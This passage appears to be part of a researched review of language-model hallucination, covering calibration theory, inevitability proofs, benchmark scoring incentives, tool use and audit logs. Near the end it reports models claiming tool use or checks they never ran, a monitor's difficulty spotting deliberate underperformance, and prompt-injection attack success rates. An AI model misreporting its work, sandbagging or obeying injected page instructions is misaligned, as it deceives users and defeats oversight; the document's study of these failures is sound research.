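Oddly, the theory also implies that making a model less calibrated could reduce its hallucinations. To test this, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older transformer models on 10,000 invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in the smallest model's training, miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucinations worse, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. The theory doesn't explain this difference. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

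The test used small models and neatly structured facts, so its results are weak evidence about current chatbots. It also wasn't entirely independent of the theory. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

### Errors that missing facts don't explain

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Tokens suit letter counting badly, and training on more documents about spelling might not help much. Theorem 1 still applies. If even the best possible parameters misclassify 10% of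 cases, a calibrated model will make errors about 20% of the time.

Invented book and article references probably belong here too. They have been one of the best-known forms of hallucination, even though publications tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are poor at storing exact titles, but they didn't test this explanation.

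Models also repeat errors from their training data, although post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model may also answer incorrectly when its training data contain few similar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Other tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, require too much computation, so the model should abstain.

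A model may also have the necessary facts and fail to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fit both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models from four companies, each tested with less and more reasoning, chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight versions made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

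Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When it missed at least one fact, it chose the wrong scientist 40% of the time. Across the eight versions, 36% to 80% of the wrong choices came from questions where the model got both facts right, and at most 5.5% came from questions where it got neither right.

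A second test used 500 everyday decisions similar to whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, a question many chatbots have failed. The person should drive because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, even though the prompts stated the conditions that decided each answer.

Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training data outweigh the detail that should decide the answer. In their mathematical version of this idea, they largely assume the conclusion, because their assumptions keep the rest of the prompt from changing the balance between the two candidates. They also found that models did better when the wrong scientist was more famous, which rules out a simple preference for familiar names. More specific associations, such as one between a person and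 a prize, could still be responsible, but they couldn't measure these without access to the training data. They designed the questions to cause this kind of failure, so the percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

An auditor usually can't tell from a wrong answer which of these causes produced it. When chatbots made up meanings for PGGB, the right one may have been missing from their training data, or it may have appeared too rarely for them to learn it.

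### Are hallucinations inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating. The proof starts with numbered lists of all the models a program can enumerate and all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

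The mathematics is sound, but the proof constructs this "truth" solely to contradict the models, and it doesn't show that models must fail on birthdays or court cases. It also allows exactly one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinations entirely by combining a calculator with a database of answers to questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and abstaining on everything else, although it could answer only a limited range of questions. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

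Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, raise a different objection. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ever ask one. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, even when Xu and colleagues' result holds. The proof doesn't show that any developer has enough data, and the amount required could be impractically large.

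In arithmetic, a program that always replies, either with an answer or by abstaining, and never answers wrongly must abstain on some questions that have a provable answer. Imamura (2026) shows this from classic results in logic in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*. The program's task is to answer yes to every statement that the axioms of arithmetic prove and no to every statement they refute, and it may abstain on the rest. It could search through all possible proofs, but on a statement that the axioms don't settle, it would search forever. Imamura notes that this worst-case result doesn't estimate how often real chatbots hallucinate.

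In the most recent challenge, from May 2026, *Innovation* shows that, under certain assumptions, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid errors. Theorem 1 might suggest otherwise, because it allows a model to avoid errors by having a large δ. Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that such a model almost certainly hallucinates too. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, an innovating model has at least a 99.9% chance of hallucinating. There is also at least a 99% chance that false statements get at least 90% of the probability it gives to new statements.

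The result assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum that isn't in its training data. In a small test, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on customer reviews and found that the share of new text closely tracked the share that judges didn't recognize as a review. This is very different from measuring a chatbot's false statements. They also note that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucinations even if the model still produces new text.

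### From base models to assistants

Theorem 1 holds for any language model, but it implies many errors only if δ is small, and post-training can make δ large. In the birthday example, an assistant could answer correctly about the 800 people whose birthdays it knows and say "I don't know" about the other 200. Its error rate would be zero and its δ would be 0.2. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

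Such an assistant would have to recognize which 200 people it doesn't know about. There is evidence that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is right, but the theorems don't show how accurate this signal can be, so they don't establish a minimum error rate for a deployed assistant that is free to abstain. Wei and colleagues showed that post-training with an abstention reward can remove many false answers.

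The theorems also don't help much with a single answer. Calculating a singleton rate requires the training data, which most companies keep private, and even an exact rate would be an average over many questions. It could show that a model is more likely to get birthdays wrong than capitals, but not whether a particular birthday is wrong. The theorems also don't explain why assistants still guess after training meant to stop them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

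## Why do false statements persist, and how common are they now?

Most tests of language models count right answers and treat "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose such a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 people the model knows nothing about. If the model abstains every time, it scores zero. If it guesses a random date every time, it gets about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, so it ranks above a model that made no false statements.

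### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test scored this way, however little the model knows. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, and a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining.

They show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. (One asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.)

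| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The more accurate model was o4-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini. But GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 76.7%. It had attempted another 62% of the questions and gained about 6 percentage points of accuracy. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, which means most of its earlier abstentions had been good decisions.

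Tests affect models indirectly. The argument is that developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a method that removes many false answers but also loses a few right ones looks worse. Better knowledge would reduce false answers but not eliminate them, because nobody can work out some answers, such as a birthday that no source lists.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards to see how common this kind of scoring is. Nine of the tests normally gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know". Models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong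 answers, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

### Penalizing wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors, as some school exams do. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess with probability p of being right then has an average score of:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so beats abstaining, only when:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

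With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should abstain, because a guess would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average. These are the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues used:

| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
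| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 on average, so the model should again abstain. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because it is easier to explain in a prompt.

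No single penalty suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. If a test deducts 9 points for a wrong answer but doesn't include that rule in the question, a model that sensibly answers whenever it is 70% sure will do badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A good model would then guess only when the rule makes guessing worthwhile, as students do in exams.

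### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026 they tested whether such a rule would make a hallucination-reducing method look better or worse. They put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

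Each cell below shows the average score without the check and then with it:

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
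| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for all four models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it falls from 0.71 to 0.61. The score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini, that share falls from 28% of the questions to 9%. The check removes almost two wrong answers for every right one it loses, but accuracy alone doesn't show the drop in wrong answers.

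When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every score. Gemini's rose from 0.71 to 0.73 even without a penalty, but that gain came from a different procedure. The no-penalty prompt included an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The fairer comparison is at a penalty of 1, where the check worked the same way whether or not the prompt stated the rule. It raised Gemini's score by 0.09 in both cases. So the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile, and stating it mainly improved scores without the check. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated that an error would lose a point.

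None of the models adjusted enough. Without the check, all four had negative average scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

### How much do incentives explain?

The experiment shows that accuracy gives developers a reason to reject a useful method, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. Evidence that scoring shapes a model's behavior is stronger for the rewards used in training than for public leaderboards. Wei and colleagues greatly reduced a Llama model's false answers by changing its training reward so that abstentions no longer counted as errors.

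The negative scores at high penalties are hard to explain by incentives alone. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models still answered too often. Training for accuracy might have left them with a habit of guessing that a sentence in the prompt can't undo. They might also have overestimated their chances of being right, in which case a better scoring rule wouldn't help until their confidence became more accurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

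Some errors probably have little to do with guessing, such as those Hu and colleagues found on questions where the models had the relevant knowledge. If a model has no internal signal of uncertainty about such an answer, a reward for abstaining can't teach it to withhold that answer selectively. Such a reward can also make a model abstain too often, as *KARL* reports.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test without a stated scoring rule is therefore closer to ordinary use, and a model that does well when the rule is stated might still misjudge what an ordinary user wants. Kalai and colleagues also sort answers only as right, wrong or abstained, which leaves out replies such as "I would guess 1837" that can be more useful than abstaining. They ran the models on default settings without equalizing cost, so the scores aren't a fair ranking of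 the four companies.

Kalai and colleagues don't think that avoiding false statements requires a very large model. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

### Measuring hallucination

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that already applies a penalty of 1. The benchmark is by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and began with 6,000 questions from business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The models have no access to search or other tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

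A second model sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate:

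hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. It is easy to mistake for the share of all questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered. It is wrong on 22% of the questions, but its hallucination rate is 22 ÷ 32, or 69%.

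Someone who has just received an answer needs a third figure, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. For this model it is 22 ÷ 90, or 24%. The three figures can put models in different orders, as these four show:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
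| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested because it often declined to answer. But it had learned so little of the material that more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, a slightly higher share than GPT-5's. Claude Fable 5.1 has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate, but its answers are much more likely to be right. Some of these figures are calculated from the published scores, and the 2026 models were tested on a revised set of questions.

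### Late 2025 and late 2026

When Artificial Analysis released the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. A model that refused every question would have placed fourth. A year later, the best scores had changed a great deal. The 2026 column comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page that the company keeps updating, as it stood in early November:

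| Best result | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score (−100 to 100) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The two columns are based on different sets of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which dropped the published questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and fixed ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change doesn't explain the improvement and probably makes it look smaller. There is also little sign that developers had trained their models on the published questions, since scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

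These rates don't describe everyday use. Version 1.1 has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Jackson and colleagues designed the original questions so that only an expert in the field would know the answer, and used leading models to check that they were hard enough. A chatbot will do far better on easy questions, such as what the capital of Poland is. Also, not all of the best figures come from publicly available models. At the end of October, Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

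Which of the two leading models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 points to 59. With the benchmark's penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2, though Fable might abstain more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty. The two tie at a penalty of roughly 0.5, so Fable is the better choice only where a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

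### Changes in the scoring

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests won't be enough while the main rankings still reward guessing. At least one has begun to change. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, and the October 2026 version gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Developers can already gain from this kind of scoring, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high index score in September partly to fewer hallucinations.

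The penalty applies to factual recall but not to the index's coding tests. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), explains that nobody should make up facts, but an attempt at new software can be useful even if it might not work. An open rubric for a coding test could state a penalty of zero.

The hallucination rate is a flawed target because it can rise when a model replaces an abstention with a right answer. If the model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions learns the answer to one question it had left blank, it becomes more useful and gives no more wrong answers than before. Its hallucination rate still rises from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31, or from 69% to 71%. With the weights in the index, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because another right answer always raises it.

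Another ranking from the same company, the second version of its Decision Index, scores confidence directly. The index covers models built to choose among options. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives each right answer 50 to 100 points and each wrong answer 0 to 50, depending on the model's confidence in its top answer. Two of the index's tests also include an option to decline, worded in ten different ways.

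### Old findings on new models

Rates of false statements can change quickly, so older studies are a poor guide to current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

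By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. Many of the expired ones were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters. The tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objects had also expired, although a finding can expire in the overall trend and remain strong in individual models. The reversal curse, hallucinations on specialized subjects and invented names for software packages had only weakened.

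Invented references have declined the most visibly. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those two models rarely invented a reference, though some others still did. Turner's commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), describes the rate for the most advanced models as at or approaching zero.

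This is good evidence that developers can nearly eliminate a well-known type of false statement, but weaker evidence about hallucination in general. Fake references were notorious and easy to check, so developers had good reason to work on them. Invented details about obscure subjects attract less attention.

Many of the older fake references are now in the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, including PubMed Central, and found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 such references. They were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI help, and they disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent. Preprint servers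 and journals caught only a fraction of them, so an auditor still has to confirm that a work cited in a published paper exists.

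## What do tools add, and do they make answers checkable?

The chatbots that made up meanings for PGGB couldn't look the letters up. Most chatbots now can, because they have tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Tools let a model draw on text it never learned. They can also leave a record of what the model looked up and what the tool returned, which an auditor doesn't have for an answer that comes from the parameters alone.

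### The tool loop

A language model only produces tokens, so it can't open a web page itself. The software around it puts each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs in the context. If the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, the software pauses generation, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then writes another call or its answer.

For the question about PGGB, the loop might go like this:

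1. The software describes a tool called web_search, which takes a query and returns short extracts from web pages.
2. The user's question, "What does PGGB stand for?", follows in the context.
3. The model writes a call to web_search with the query "PGGB abbreviation".
4. The software runs the search and adds an extract from *Building pangenome graphs* that spells out the name.
5. The model writes that PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder and links to the paper.

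The model still writes the text in steps 3 and 5 token by token, but by step 5 the context contains the right phrase. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, "Pan" had a 9% chance of coming next, which might rise to 99% after the search. But nothing in the loop forces the answer to agree with the search result.

Two early papers shaped later work on tool use. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) gave a model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with calls to a simple Wikipedia search. It found that an uninformative search result could derail the reasoning that followed. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) trained a model to use tools by training it on ordinary text with useful tool calls added. The model itself inserted possible calls, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the next tokens easier to predict. For example, if a text reports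 that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, a calculator's result of 0.29 makes "29%" more probable.

Developers now teach tool use during post-training, and a model can make many tool calls for a single answer. OpenAI says its o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025, search the web, run Python code and crop images while reasoning.

Some systems search automatically instead of letting the model decide whether to search. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for text related to the user's question and puts the best matches in the context before the model writes anything.

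### The Model Context Protocol

Every tool needs an agreed format for its description, calls and results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for this. A program called a server offers the tools, and the chatbot's software, the client, passes messages between the server and the model. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers these messages, describes a weather tool as an example. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives the name "get_weather", a description and a note that the tool needs a location. When the model outputs a call to this tool with the location "New York", the client sends the call to the server, which returns "72°F" and "Partly cloudy".

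A failed call also produces a result. If the model requests a flight on a past date, the server can return an error message that the date must be in the future. Clients should pass these errors to the model so it can correct the call. The server can also declare the form of its results, for instance that a temperature is a number. The client can then reject "warm", but it can't detect that 22.5 should have been 12.5.

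Some features of the Model Context Protocol (2026) help an auditor. The July revision removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on a connection to link a call to earlier ones. If one call creates a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model has to include it in the next call. An auditor can then see the link between the two calls in the messages. The list of tools can still change over time or with a user's permissions, so a full record needs to include the list as it stood when the model answered.

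The specification also recommends that applications show when a model uses a tool and let a person refuse the call. It doesn't require either.

### What a log can prove

If a company saves every tool call and result, its log shows which query the software sent and what came back. The log should contain the returned text as well as the link, because web pages change. A complete log can also expose false claims about the process, such as an answer that mentions a search the software never ran.

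The log can't show that the answer followed from the tool's result. Suppose a model searches for the capital of Poland, receives a page that names Warsaw and answers "Warsaw". It might have given the same answer without the page. An auditor with access to the model could test this by changing "Warsaw" to "Kraków" in the saved result and generating the answer again. If the answer changes to "Kraków", the model was relying on the page. If it stays the same, the model may have answered from its parameters or rejected the altered page as wrong.

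Developers face a similar limit when they monitor their own models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor given a model's actions and tool results but not its reasoning can catch many highly destructive acts. It has more trouble telling an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance.

Calculations are easier to audit than searches. A calculator would have shown that GPT-4's claim that 9677 equals 13 × 745 was false, and it will give the same result next year. An auditor can also rerun saved code if its inputs were saved too. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow, so the saved results may be the only evidence of what the model received.

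### Points of failure

A search can go wrong in at least five places, and the log helps more with some than with others:

| Failure | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The model answers "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" from its parameters | The absence of a query |
| Poor query | The model searches for "PGGB investment fund" | The query, but not what a better one would have found |
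| Bad source | The search returns a page with an invented meaning | The page, but not whether it is right |
| Misreading | The paper describes a method that needs no reference genome, and the answer states the opposite | Text that a reader can compare with the answer |
| Unsupported citation | The answer gives a release date and links to a page that doesn't mention it | Text that a reader can compare with the claim |

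A web page can also contain hidden instructions, which the model may follow because the tool's result enters the same context as the user's instructions. This attack is called prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models with 1,810 such attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario. The attacks were selected for the test, so ordinary web pages pose a much smaller risk.

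### Legal research tools

Legal publishers were early to promote retrieval as a cure for hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these publishers' products with more than 200 open-ended legal questions, which they wrote and registered before the study began. *AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34% of the time.

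The journal version has nearly the same rates and a comparison with GPT-4, which hallucinated 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal products hallucinated less often, but retrieval may not be the only reason, since they may also have used different underlying models and instructions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the flaws appear to belong to older versions of the products. But a newer benchmark took most of its legal questions from the study.

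### HalluHard

That benchmark comes from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require the model under test to cite a source for each factual claim.

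An automated judge then splits the answers on law, research and medicine into separate claims. For each claim, it looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for invented software packages, imports and functions instead. A single one fails the whole answer.

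Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5. These are their hallucination rates, without search and then with it:

| Field | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
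| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming, but those increases were small enough to be chance.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Subtracting the claims whose source doesn't check out from all the failed claims gives the share that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

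| Model | Source doesn't check out | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the missing or wrong references for both GPT-5.2 and Claude, but it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. If a reader checked only that each source exists, 49% of the GPT-5.2 claims and 24% of the Claude claims that passed would still be unsupported, even with search.

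In Fan and colleagues' example of such a claim, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. The reference is correct, and only someone who reads the paper would notice the error.

The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, which may be part of the problem, since many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model given only a title and a summary can cite the right paper but still has to fill in its details without the full text. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias, which probably explains some of the difference between them.

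A model also has to detect when it needs to search. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave just enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, models may be least likely to search for obscure facts, which are among those they most need to look up.

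### How far to trust the HalluHard rates

A true statement with the wrong source fails the test, so HalluHard's rates measure whether citations are reliable more than whether answers are right. The judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the source was correct and 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time, so some cases are unclear even to people.

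The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on ChatGPT conversations, shows that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5 with reasoning were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. GPT-5 made at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses, and o3 did in 22.0%.

Search greatly improves accuracy on short questions with a single answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 with reasoning got 55% of SimpleQA right without the web, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% with search. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong, so little room for improvement remains. A single web page often contains the answer to a SimpleQA question, whereas a HalluHard answer may combine a dozen claims from several documents.

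Both models in the HalluHard comparison are about a year old, and newer ones may do much better. They could still misrepresent the sources they find, because a better search engine alone doesn't fix that.

### Invented tool use

Models sometimes describe using tools that they never used. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often described actions it had not taken for the user. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer, although it had no laptop and no tool for running code.

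One explanation is that training rewarded such claims. If a grader can't see whether a calculation took place, an answer that reports one may score higher than an admission that the model couldn't do it. While developing GPT-5, OpenAI therefore gave the model tasks that it couldn't complete, some with tools that were switched off or returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting the problem. It then measured how often the responses misrepresented what had happened:

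| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool that doesn't work | 61% | 11% |
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These rates come from situations designed to cause trouble. In a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use, an automated monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. The flags cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor, and in a separate check about a fifth of the monitor's flags were false alarms. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, leaving out citations that its instructions required. OpenAI notes that in many of those cases there was no relevant source to cite.

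The problem has since become smaller, but it is hard to tell by how much. OpenAI gave newer models a task that called for a search when no search tool was available. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In programming tasks, it misrepresented its work four times as often, for example by reporting checks it hadn't run. These ratios don't measure how common the behavior still is, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such claims in its own products, so users of those products should see fewer of them.

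OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The announcement also describes a threefold drop in false claims about the model's own abilities, so the benchmark probably measures those. Outsiders can't easily confirm this. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

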